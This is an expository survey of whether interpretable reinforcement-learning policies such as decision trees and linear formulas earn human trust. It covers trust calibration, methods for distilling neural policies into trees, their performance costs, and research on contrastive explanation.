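# Whether interpretable policies earn human trust: the argument, the psychology of explanation and the experiments

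## The argument that a readable policy will be trusted

A policy is the rule by which an automated agent chooses its actions. The agent may be a robot, a program that runs a gas turbine, or one that advises a network administrator during an attack. Engineers often train a neural network to serve as the policy, but the network consists of long lists of numbers that give a reader little idea of what the agent will do. Other researchers build interpretable policies, such as short formulas or small decision trees, which a person can read and follow by eye or by hand. One reason they commonly give is that people will trust a policy they can read, and so will use it.

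The claim that people will trust a readable policy is psychological, but most of the papers that make it are about algorithms. Judging it requires some terms from both psychology and machine learning.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent might be the controller of a home heating system. Once an hour it reads the room temperature and whether anyone is at home or due back within the hour. These readings are the state. The controller has two actions, heating on and heating off. After each hour it receives a reward, a number the designer chose to reflect what the household wants, such as −1 for an hour in which somebody sits in the cold and −0.2 for an hour of burning gas. The policy gives the action for each state, written $a = \pi(s)$.

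The best reward in the next hour is not always worth having, so learning algorithms look for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over time,

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, heating an empty house for the hour before the family returns costs 0.2 at once and spares them a cold hour worth 0.9, so a good policy preheats.

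One policy for this house first checks whether anyone is at home or due within the hour. If not, it turns the heating off. If so, it checks whether the room is below 19 degrees, then turns the heating on if it is and off if it isn't. This policy is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action.

A neural network could do the same job. It would multiply each reading by a weight, add up the results, apply a curved function to the sum and pass the output to the next layer, which repeats the process. No single weight has to correspond to "somebody is at home". Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, test policies on a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill, which has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Its state is two numbers, position and velocity. A one-term policy gets the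 car to the top by pushing in whatever direction it is already moving. On a scale that counts the symbols in a formula and gives more points to awkward ones (1 for a variable or a plus sign, 5 for an "if"), that policy scores 1. Their neural network for the same car, with two hidden layers of ten units, would score 1,581 if written out as a formula. For a simulated industrial plant, the network's score was 43,617. Both networks are small; Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, describe policies with thousands to millions of parameters that interact in non-linear ways. A model whose inner workings are hidden from the user or too complex to follow is called a black box.

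### What it takes to read a policy

Simulatability usually means how well a person can work out what a model will do from its description. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes the strict version, in which a person takes the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, steps through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton was writing mainly about models that make predictions, but *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the idea to agents that act.

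Lipton noted that simulatability can refer either to the computation behind a single output or to the size of the whole model. The two can differ greatly in a decision tree: a balanced tree with 1,024 end points needs only ten tests to produce an action, but it contains 1,023 tests in total. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, let their trees grow to this size before cutting them back. An operator who wonders why the heating has come on needs to follow only one path through such a tree, while a safety inspector who wants to know whether any state leads to a dangerous action has to understand the whole tree.

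The form of a policy is therefore a poor guide to whether people can understand it. Lipton argues that no class of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Understanding a policy also depends on its inputs. If a tree's first test is "feature 17 above 0.42", a person can work through the tree by hand and learn nothing about the house from it.

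### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Researchers were studying trust in automation well before the current interest in readable policies. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behavior. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because intentions and circumstances come between the two. An operator who trusts the automation may have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than doing the job by hand.

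Researchers can measure stated trust, usually by asking people to rate it on a scale, and reliance, which is whether people follow the system's advice or leave it in control. What counts as reliance depends on the setting. According to *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 paper on driving automation, a driver who trusts a car that can drive itself for stretches will probably keep the system switched on and watch the road less.

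People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation failed. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost whatever benefit these offered. The first failure is misuse, which too much trust encourages, and the second is disuse, which results from too little. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See add that trust should be specific to the functions that deserve it. For someone supervising a policy, calibrated trust is therefore high where the policy is right and low where it is wrong.

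*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) later defined trust more strictly, as trust that a system will keep a particular contract. The householder may trust the controller to have the room warm by six but not to keep the bill down. Under this definition, the person must believe the system can keep the contract and accept being vulnerable to its actions, so there is no trust where the person perceives no risk. The paper calls trust warranted when it is caused by the system's real ability to keep the contract. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, secretly making the system worse or better, and measuring it again. If an attractive display caused the trust, the level of trust will stay the same, and that trust is unwarranted even if the system happens to be good.

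### The four steps

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reports the standard argument for readable policies as the "running hypothesis" of explainable AI research as a whole. If engineers build more transparent systems, users will be better equipped to "understand and therefore trust" them. The motive, according to Miller, is that many AI applications see little use, partly because their users do not trust them. Applied to policies, the argument is that people will understand a readable policy, therefore trust it, and therefore use it.

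1. A readable form gives people an understanding of the policy.
2. Understanding the policy leads them to trust it.
3. Trusting the policy leads them to use it.
4. Using the policy leads to better decisions.

Hardly anybody states all four. Papers tend to assert one or two links and leave the reader to supply the rest.

In *Conservative Q-Improvement*, Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) write that a tree of reasonable size with labeled attributes lets a person understand a policy's behavior without watching it run. In a separate paper, Topin and colleagues likewise hold that people can understand how a small enough tree works and consider the whole tree at once. Both claims depend mostly on the tree's size, but neither paper gives a numerical limit.

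**From understanding to trust.** Roth and colleagues say that people find it hard to trust decisions that nobody can verify. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to guard a simulated computer network and recommend steps to a human analyst. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, they write that policies that are easier to interpret are "more likely to be trusted by a human operator". *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) turns policies into short computer programs and says that these "can naturally be better trusted" because people can read them.

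The claim that people will naturally trust a readable policy assumes that they can judge its reasoning and will agree with it. Jacovi and Miller distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from a system's reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which comes from its record. A doctor earns intrinsic trust by citing respectable studies and extrinsic trust through a long history of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand how the system really reasons and that this reasoning match the user's own idea of good reasoning. A layperson who reads a small decision tree for an expert task may follow every branch without knowing whether the branches are sensible, so on this account simplicity alone earns the tree no intrinsic trust. A reader who does have views about good reasoning may find that the tree contradicts them.

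Lee and See raise a different difficulty, though they were not writing about readable policies. In their review, trust guides reliance precisely when the automation is too complex to understand completely, and it substitutes for supervision where supervision is impractical. If that is right, a householder who knows the whole heating policy has less need of trust, since they can work out what it will do. Understanding the policy would then change their reliance partly without changing their trust, and a scale that rates trust might miss the effect.

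Mern and colleagues say that the lack of interpretability lowers users' trust in neural-network policies and so confines them to low-impact tasks such as video games. Other authors link readability to use with little or no mention of trust. Hein and colleagues, all at Siemens, write that experts are more likely to deploy a controller that is understandable and easy to evaluate. They call this acceptance, and the experts they have in mind are engineers who run wind and gas turbines. Roth and colleagues say that organizations are slower to adopt black boxes. Topin and colleagues say that where regulation or safety rules are strict, nobody can deploy a deep-learning policy unless an operator can readily inspect it. Evidence about engineers' willingness, firms' habits or regulators' demands need not apply to the other two.

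**From use to better decisions.** A policy that performs well in simulation may not improve decisions when a person stays in charge. The papers argue for this link least, perhaps because the good performance makes it look obvious. In an invented case, a policy recommends "on" or "off" 100 times and is right 80 times, and a person who rejects a recommendation takes the opposite action. Somebody who accepts every recommendation is right 80 times. Somebody who accepts 80 without regard to their quality is right only 68 times on average, by accepting 64 good recommendations and refusing 4 bad ones. A third person also accepts 80, but is right 92 times, by accepting 76 good ones and refusing 16 bad ones. The last two rely on the policy equally often, and the difference in their results comes from calibration, meaning how well they choose which recommendations to refuse.

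Lipton also argues that the case for giving a model full control depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as how often it is right. If it errs only on cases that people also get wrong, handing over control loses nothing. But if it errs on cases that people find easy, there may always be a benefit to keeping a human in charge.

### The best case for readability

Lipton observes that if trust only meant confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model would be demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. The best reply is that tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test, and a readable policy also shows what will happen in the others.

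The heating tree above has a fault of this kind. It never heats an empty house, so the pipes will freeze if the family is away during a hard frost. A trial that runs from April to October will not reveal this, but anyone who reads the first line of the policy can see it. Lipton retells a real case from medicine, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A model for predicting death from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were at *lower* risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. Measuring the model's accuracy on more records would not have revealed the problem, because those records would have shown the same pattern. Someone who can read what the model has learned has a chance of catching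 the problem before deployment.

Hein and colleagues likewise argue that engineers can address safety concerns about industrial controllers more easily when they fully understand the policy, including how it extends to regions of the state space with little data. The survey of interpretable reinforcement learning adds that people can inspect a readable policy for spurious features, debug it more easily, and check whether it respects the ethical principles its stakeholders agreed on. It also makes the legal argument that verification and accountability require more transparent systems. If an automated vehicle injures someone, a court will want to know why it acted as it did. The paper on program policies mentions contestability. A program's trace gives a chain of reasoning for each action, so a person affected by a decision has something specific to dispute. Readable policies can also be edited.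 Roth and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner goes on a diet and changes the relevant rule directly, instead of waiting for the robot to learn the new preference over weeks of meals.

Mern and colleagues aim for a somewhat different benefit, letting an analyst look several moves ahead before agreeing to the first. Each node in their trees is an action rather than a test of the state, and the branches show what the agent is likely to do next, with probabilities. The tree is a surrogate policy, a simple policy fitted to imitate a complex one. It helps only to the extent that it has high fidelity (chooses the same actions as the original) or that the agent is made to stay within the tree.

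These are good arguments, and they hold even if trust does not rise. An inspector who finds the frozen-pipes fault should trust the policy less, and Jacovi and Miller count increased distrust of an untrustworthy system among the proper aims of explanation. The operator also doesn't have to read the policy. A specialist can examine it and vouch for it, and Jacovi and Miller class the operator's resulting trust, which rests on the specialist's word, as extrinsic. The case for inspection and accountability is therefore much stronger than the claim that ordinary users will trust a policy because they can read it. The survey says only that explainable systems would "arguably" be more trustworthy, and concedes that trust also depends on things like a person's goals and aversion to risk.

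### What the authors tested and what they assumed

The papers that make the argument are careful experimental work, on algorithms.

| Work | Form of the readable policy | What its authors measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues | Short formula | Control performance; weighted count of symbols |
| Roth and colleagues | Decision tree | Reward; size of the tree |
| Topin and colleagues | Decision tree | Reward; depth and number of nodes |
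| Mern and colleagues | Tree of likely future actions | Performance against the original policy; depth |
| Ringer and Tokic | Pruned decision tree | Reward; number of end points |

None of the five papers showed people a policy and asked what they understood or trusted. Hein and colleagues base their claim about experts on experience in industry, which deserves some weight because they worked with those experts. But even their complexity scale came from a commercial software package. They suggest that experts could set the weights themselves, but they did not ask any to do so. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they "assume" smaller trees are more interpretable. They support this with earlier work, including a report that chess experts struggled to follow a program that explained itself through a very large tree. That report suggests that very large trees are hard to follow, but it doesn't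 show that small ones are easy to follow. Their source for the slow adoption of black boxes is a workshop paper on data mining and cost estimation, not robotics.

The program-policy paper is a partial exception, because it had people read and edit its programs to improve them. That provides evidence about whether people can understand the programs, but the paper has no such evidence for its statement about trust.

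The argument has changed little since. In 2026 Ringer and Tokic still open by calling interpretation "a prerequisite for trustworthiness". But on Jacovi and Miller's definitions, a policy that reliably keeps its contract is trustworthy whether or not anyone can read it, unless being readable is part of the contract. Ringer and Tokic also write that studies with human subjects have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite two works for this. One is an essay in which Lipton reports no such study and denies that trees are inherently interpretable, and the other is a self-described position paper. Ringer and Tokic do acknowledge that they measured only proxies and that controlled user studies are still needed.

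Some authors have begun to run experiments with people. *ReShap* (2026) tests understanding directly by showing participants situations from Atari games along with a readable policy, and asking them to work out the agent's next action by hand. The same participants also watch clips of play and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions on a five-point scale. These ratings are harder to interpret, since they may reflect how well an agent plays as much as whether its policy is readable. Viewers also have nothing to lose if an agent plays badly, so the ratings do not measure trust as Jacovi and Miller define it.

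## How readable policies are made and what they cost

Most readable policies take the form of a decision tree, a rule list, an equation or a short program. Researchers either train the readable policy directly or train a neural network first and then fit a simpler policy to its behavior. Both methods can reduce performance, by an amount that varies greatly from task to task. The second method also produces a policy separate from the network, and people who read it may draw false conclusions about the network.

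### Trees, lists, equations and programs

An ordinary decision tree compares one reading with one threshold at each step. A rule list is a tree in which one answer to each test leads straight to an action, so the reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. The heating policy described earlier has this shape, since its first test leads straight to "off" if the house is empty.

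Policies written as equations give each action a score. In a linear policy, the score is a weighted sum of the readings, with separate weights for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Short programs can combine tests with arithmetic and add loops, such as "move forward until something blocks the way".

Some trees are much harder to follow than ordinary ones. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes oblique trees, which test a weighted sum of several readings at once, and soft trees, in which every test sends part of the decision down each branch. A reader therefore has no single path to trace through a soft tree.

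### A policy worked by hand

The underpowered car that has to rock its way up a hill is a standard test problem called MountainCar. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a linear policy for a version with three actions. With $p$ for the car's position and $v$ for its velocity (positive to the right), the scores are

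$$\text{push left: } 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575$$
$$\text{no push: } -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.630$$
$$\text{push right: } -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054$$

Suppose the car is at position −0.5, close to the bottom of the valley, and rolling right at 0.01. The score for pushing left is −0.4845 − 0.3083 + 0.575, or about −0.22. The scores for no push and for pushing right are about −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. If it is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are about 0.40 for pushing left, −0.75 for no push and 0.35 for pushing right, so the car pushes left.

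Each decision takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and a couple of comparisons. Anyone with a pencil can do that, so the policy passes Lipton's strict test of simulatability. But a person could work through a hundred states this way and still not understand what the car is doing.

The two states above suggest the same strategy as the one-term policy described earlier, pushing the way the car is already moving. That is roughly right. Subtracting the score for "left" from the score for "right" shows that pushing right wins whenever

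$$v > 0.0443p + 0.0133$$

At position −0.5 the boundary is about −0.009, so a car drifting left at 0.005 gets a push to the right, against its motion. At −1.2, the far left of the track, the boundary is about −0.04, so the car brakes as it nears the edge. The policy chooses "no push" only when the car is already moving right at high speed. Getting any of this from the three formulas takes algebra that isn't needed to compute an action. Even with the inequality, a reader can't tell why pushing left helps a car that has to go right without also knowing that the engine is too weak to climb the hill from a standstill, which appears nowhere in the policy.

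A different form can make the strategy easier to see. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) shows a decision tree for a version of the same problem in which the car also chooses how hard to push. The tree's main rule is to accelerate left if the velocity is negative and right if it is positive, and the car's position mostly determines the force.

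### Training the readable policy directly

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would raise the reward, makes the change and repeats. This doesn't work for yes-or-no tests, because moving a threshold from 19 degrees to 19.01 usually changes no action and occasionally flips one completely, so there is no usable gradient.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, get around the problem by training a soft tree and hardening it afterwards. Each test in the soft tree gives a number between 0 and 1,

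$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \varphi)}}$$

where $x$ is the list of readings, $\beta$ a list of weights, $\varphi$ the threshold and $\alpha$ the steepness of the curve. The tree's output is $\mu$ times the recommendation of one branch plus $1-\mu$ times that of the other. Everything in this formula changes smoothly, so gradient descent works. After training, the program keeps only the reading with the largest weight at each test, divides the threshold by that weight and replaces the curve with a sharp yes or no. Each end point keeps only its most probable action.

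Hardening can change what the policy does. For example, a soft test might have weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two readings and a threshold of 0.4. Hardening drops the second reading and leaves "is the first reading above 0.5?" If the readings are 0.4 and 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.86, which is over the threshold, so the soft test favours yes, but the hard test gives no. If this happens near the top of the tree, the agent ends up in a different part of it.

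Silva and colleagues found that the drop in score depended on the task. In cart pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the average score went from 500 to 499.5. In lunar lander, where the agent has to set a spacecraft down gently, it fell from 97.9 to −88. But the soft tree was not landing well to begin with, and neither was Silva's neural network, at 87.7, since Kohler and colleagues count that task as solved at 200. A tree for tracking wildfires with drones went from −32.0 to −36.4, still far better than the neural network's −86.7. A rule list for a StarCraft mini-game dropped from 11.3 to 0.7.

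Marton and colleagues removed the hardening step with SYMPOL, a method that uses a hard tree throughout training. The agent always acts on sharp yes-or-no tests, and the program treats them as smooth only when calculating how to adjust the tree. To measure how much reward is lost in conversion, the researchers divided the difference in reward between the trained and deployed policies by the spread of the scores. By convention, a result above 0.8 is large. The result was 3.1 for hardened soft trees and practically zero for SYMPOL.

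SYMPOL still scored only −57 on lunar lander, against 241 for a neural network and −221 for a hardened soft tree. Avoiding the conversion loss closed about a third of the gap between the hardened tree and the network. The rest may come from the limits of a small tree (SYMPOL's averaged about 50 nodes, including end points) or from the difficulty of finding a good one.

### Copying a neural network

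The other route is distillation, which means training a simple model (the student) to reproduce the behavior of a complex one (the teacher). The obvious method, called behavior cloning, is to let the teacher control the agent, record each state and the action the teacher chose, and fit a decision tree to the records. But the records cover only the states the teacher reaches, so when the tree makes a small mistake, the agent may end up in a state for which the tree had no training examples.

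An algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects examples in the places the student goes as well. It works like this:

1. The network controls the agent for a number of episodes, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree controls the agent. The program records the states the agent now reaches, and labels each one with the action the *network* would have taken there.
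4. The program adds the new records to the old ones, fits a fresh tree to all of them and returns to step 3, for as many rounds as the researcher has chosen.

Kohler and colleagues compared the two methods on classic control problems and simulated robots, and DAgger produced clearly better copies than cloning.

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses the example of a corridor to show why this is a mistake. The largest reward is behind a side door near the left end, and one almost as large is at the right end. The teacher walks left and turns in at the door. A student that always goes left copies the teacher everywhere except at the door, which it walks past, and so earns nothing, while a student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but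 collects nearly the full reward.

Their remedy, Q-DAgger, follows the same loop but weights each recorded state by how much a mistake there could cost:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the teacher, and $V(s)$ is the total it can expect if it follows the teacher from state $s$ onward. In the heating example, failing to preheat the house before the family returns saves 0.2 in gas but adds 0.9 in discomfort, so this state gets a weight of about 0.7. Heating the house when nobody is returning wastes 0.2, so this second state gets a weight of 0.2. When a tree is too small to match the teacher everywhere, the fitting program will sacrifice accuracy in the second state before it does so in the first.

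On the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score with DAgger, but only 769 nodes with VIPER, their version of Q-DAgger for trees. However, Marton and colleagues later found that VIPER did about as well as a simple DAgger-style copy when the trees were small enough to read, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size.

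Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that a computer could check, and a computer can go through every path in a tree of 769 nodes. Such a tree is not really meant for human readers. The same is true of the trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which contain about 1,800 tests per agent at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. The paper describes the most frequently tested readings as an "interpretable audit trail", and a person could follow one decision through 15 or 20 tests, but the whole tree is too large for a person to understand by reading it.

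### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used two computer measurements as proxies for Lipton's two meanings of simulatability. They used the time a policy takes to produce an action to estimate the effort of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it.

Neither number is much use for comparing policies that run on different software. One policy may call a fast library routine that runs thousands of operations from a single line, while another writes out each operation. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program that does one operation after another. The MountainCar formulas above come from an unfolded program. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got almost identical scores regardless of size, which contradicts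 earlier user studies, in which people rated trees of different sizes differently.

The researchers distilled existing neural networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies: linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees, and very small neural networks. About 35,000 were for classic control problems, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. Trees were more readable than neural networks when the researchers measured readability by computing time. When they measured it by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, as Lipton had argued.

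No form of policy gave the best balance of readability and reward on every task. A small neural network was best on lunar lander, and a tree was best on Pong. Simpler policies sometimes lost no reward, and on Pong they succeeded where the more complicated ones failed. But none of the small policies could solve the submarine game *Seaquest*, whose state has 180 readings. The number of readings in a task's state was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

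These measurements are useful for comparing thousands of policies, and they reproduce some of what user studies had found. But they measure a computer's work. A processor easily multiplies by 30.830, while most people would much rather check whether the car is moving left. Replacing "s[1]" with "velocity" makes the MountainCar program longer, so it counts as less readable by size, though any human reader would prefer it. Neither measure can detect whether a reader has noticed that the car is rocking back and forth.

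### The cost in performance

Each row of the table compares either a policy's scores before and after researchers made it readable, or the scores of a readable policy and a neural network on the same task. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Work | Task | Comparison policy | Readable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Cart pole | 500 (soft tree) | 499.5 |
| Silva and colleagues | Lunar lander | 97.9 (soft tree) | −88 |
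| Marton and colleagues | Lunar lander | 241 (network) | −57 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Lunar lander | 149 (network) | 233 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Swimmer (simulated robot) | 355 (network) | 355 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Half-cheetah (simulated robot) | 8,898 (network) | 5,023 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Walker (simulated robot) | 3,917 (network) | 1,815 |

Readable policies do very badly on lunar lander in two rows of the table and succeed in another. Ringer and Tokic's trees could have as many as 1,024 end points, which helps. They also distilled an existing network, and suggest the tree beat it because the network had fitted its training too closely.

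Their pruning experiments show how small such a tree can get. One method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones and runs the policy again. If the reward drops too far, the program restores the batch and tries removing half of it. This check is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. On a version of lunar lander with continuous engine control, the full tree averaged 236.5. The average fell to 163.5 at 126 end points but rose to 206.4 at 32, just above the mark for solving the task. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations between about 90 and 165, so the recovery may be partly luck.

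Still, a tree with 32 end points has 63 nodes, not many more than the SYMPOL trees that averaged −57. The two versions of the task differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that published losses reflect the training method at least as much as the limits of small trees. The trade-off between score and readability seems harder to avoid for the more difficult simulated robots. Bastani and colleagues' tree came within about 4 percent of their network's score on half-cheetah, but it had 9,757 nodes.

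Pruning by use can also remove rules that are needed in conditions the test runs didn't cover. If someone adds a frost rule to the heating tree and then prunes the tree using test runs from the summer, the agent will never visit that branch, so removing it won't lower the average reward.

*ReShap* reports how much of a network's return different surrogates keep. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, its trees matched two of the three networks almost exactly. The third network always chose the same action, so copying it wasn't a useful test. On *Road Runner*, the trees kept 98.9 and 102.7 percent of the network's return. On lunar lander, they kept between 45.6 and 81.8 percent, depending on how the researchers had trained the network.

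Linear regression did very badly, with −1,471 percent in the worst case, partly because it treats action numbers as quantities. In lunar lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a model that averages left and right can fire the main engine instead. *ReShap* also trains its surrogates only on states that the original network visited, as behavior cloning does, which makes them less reliable once errors have taken the lander somewhere new.

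In these experiments, the printed trees differed slightly from the trees that were scored. *ReShap* cuts its printed trees to a depth of three to fit the page, and participants in its user study worked from such a drawing, but the scores belong to the full trees. Silva and colleagues also shortened their printed trees, but by removing redundant nodes. Cutting at a fixed depth can change the action the tree chooses, so a person who understands the drawing may not understand the policy that earned the score. The Atari trees are also hard to understand because they test features with names like $F_{13}$, which a neural network extracted from the screen and which have no stated meaning. Lunar lander's features are physical quantities such as vertical speed.

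### When the copy misleads

For one network on lunar lander, *ReShap*'s tree chose the same action as the original in 78.0 percent of states and earned 45.6 percent of the original's return. A copy based on logistic regression, which calculates a probability for each action from a weighted sum, agreed in 73.0 percent of states but earned 198.4 percent of the return. *ReShap* concludes that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense if the copy will fly the lander. If the network stays in control and people read the copy to predict its actions, fidelity matters more, because a copy that earns twice the network's return does not accurately describe the network.

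Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a simplified Pong into a decision tree of 31 nodes, and both played perfectly in tests. An automatic checker then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree made the paddle oscillate and sometimes miss, a fault the original network did not have. An engineer who read the tree as an account of the network would have wrongly reported this fault in the network, and could have missed any real ones. The researchers meant to use the tree itself, so the discovery helped them. They added one test at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses.

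Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the general case against explaining a black box with a second model. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first, so the second must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong a tenth of the time and users can't tell when, they can't trust the explanation or the black box.

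A model fitted to imitate another system can also match its outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model could use race to reproduce the scores of a system that doesn't use race. Whether or not COMPAS is fair, ProPublica's model could not show how COMPAS worked.

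Rudin argues that people should use models that are readable from the start, and calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data, and the team improved accuracy more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

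Marton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning that supports Rudin's view. They trained a tree to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. Because the tree was itself the policy, they could read exactly what it had learned. It followed the wall and had no rule for finding the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen the flaw by looking at them.

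Rudin's evidence on accuracy is harder to apply to policies. It comes mostly from predictions from tables of meaningful data, where one wrong prediction does not affect the next. A policy's mistakes change the states it faces later, so small differences can build up. Results on swimmer and cart pole fit Rudin's claim, but those on half-cheetah and walker so far do not.

Defenders of surrogates question whether an explanation has to be perfectly faithful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely distort their models on purpose. A physics teacher who ignores friction, for example, is not deceiving anyone. Sullivan wants to distinguish legitimate idealizations from deceptive explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximations can improve clinicians' working understanding of a black box and help them justify their decisions.

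This reply works better against Rudin's first objection than the second. Users of a surrogate policy can often tell when it is wrong about the network's action, because a program can run both and warn the operator whenever they disagree. Q-DAgger's weights could also show whether the disagreement matters much. Similarly, a physicist who leaves friction out of a model knows roughly when it will matter.

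A surrogate can give the wrong reason for a network's actions without lowering its fidelity score. Suppose a network heats the house when somebody is at home, and during the trial the family is always at home from five until ten and out at all other times. A surrogate that tests the clock instead would match the network on every recorded state. A householder who read it would wrongly conclude that the heating runs on a timer, and would discover the mistake only when somebody was at home outside those hours and the heating came on.

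## What people look for in an explanation

Philosophers and psychologists were studying how people explain things to each other long before researchers began turning neural networks into decision trees. Researchers in explainable AI made little use of that work at first. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed a reading list compiled for a workshop on the subject. Only one of the 17 relevant papers based its method on studies of human explanation. Of the 14 papers that had something to test, only four tested it on people. The sample was small and is now nine years old.

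Miller's review draws on more than 250 publications and has four main findings. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. And they expect the explainer to take account of what they already know, as in any conversation.

The review focuses on what Miller calls everyday explanations, which are explanations of why a particular event happened. Miller chose this focus because users lose trust when they can't understand something a system has done. A readable policy is a general rule that covers every event, so the review's findings don't automatically apply to it.

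### Facts and foils

In most of the theories Miller reviews in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a question about why something happened has two parts, the fact and the foil. The fact is the event that happened, and the foil is the alternative that the asker expected or had in mind. An answer that addresses both is a contrastive explanation. People often leave the foil unspoken, which can cause confusion. Miller retells the story of a journalist who asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist presumably wanted to know why Sutton was a robber at all, but Sutton explained why he preferred banks to other targets.

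The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) proposed a "difference condition" for good explanations. To explain why $P$ happened rather than $Q$, the explainer must identify a cause of $P$ that had no counterpart in the events that led to $Q$ not happening.

The same action by the same two-test policy can have different explanations, depending on which case it is compared with. Suppose the heating came on at four on Tuesday, when the room was at 17 degrees and somebody was due home by five. At four on Monday the room was also at 17 degrees, but nobody was due and the heating stayed off. On Sunday the family was at home, but the room was at 20 degrees and the heating stayed off. If the householder asks why the heating came on on Tuesday but not on Monday, the answer is that somebody was due home. The cold was also a cause, but the room was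 just as cold on Monday, so the cold doesn't explain the difference. If the householder asks why the heating came on on Tuesday but not on Sunday, the answer is that the room was cold.

People also ask why one thing happened instead of another, such as why the heating is on rather than off. They tend to do this when a system surprises them, and the alternative they name (the foil) then shows what they have misunderstood. But the question can have more than one answer. The heating would have been off if nobody had been due home, and also if the room had been warmer, so someone has to work out which of these the householder was thinking of.

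An explainer who knows the foil can leave out everything the two cases share. Miller gives the example of a program that correctly labels a picture as a crow. If someone asks why it didn't choose "magpie", the explainer can skip the beak, feathers and feet, which magpies also have, and only needs to mention what differs, such as the magpie's white coloring.

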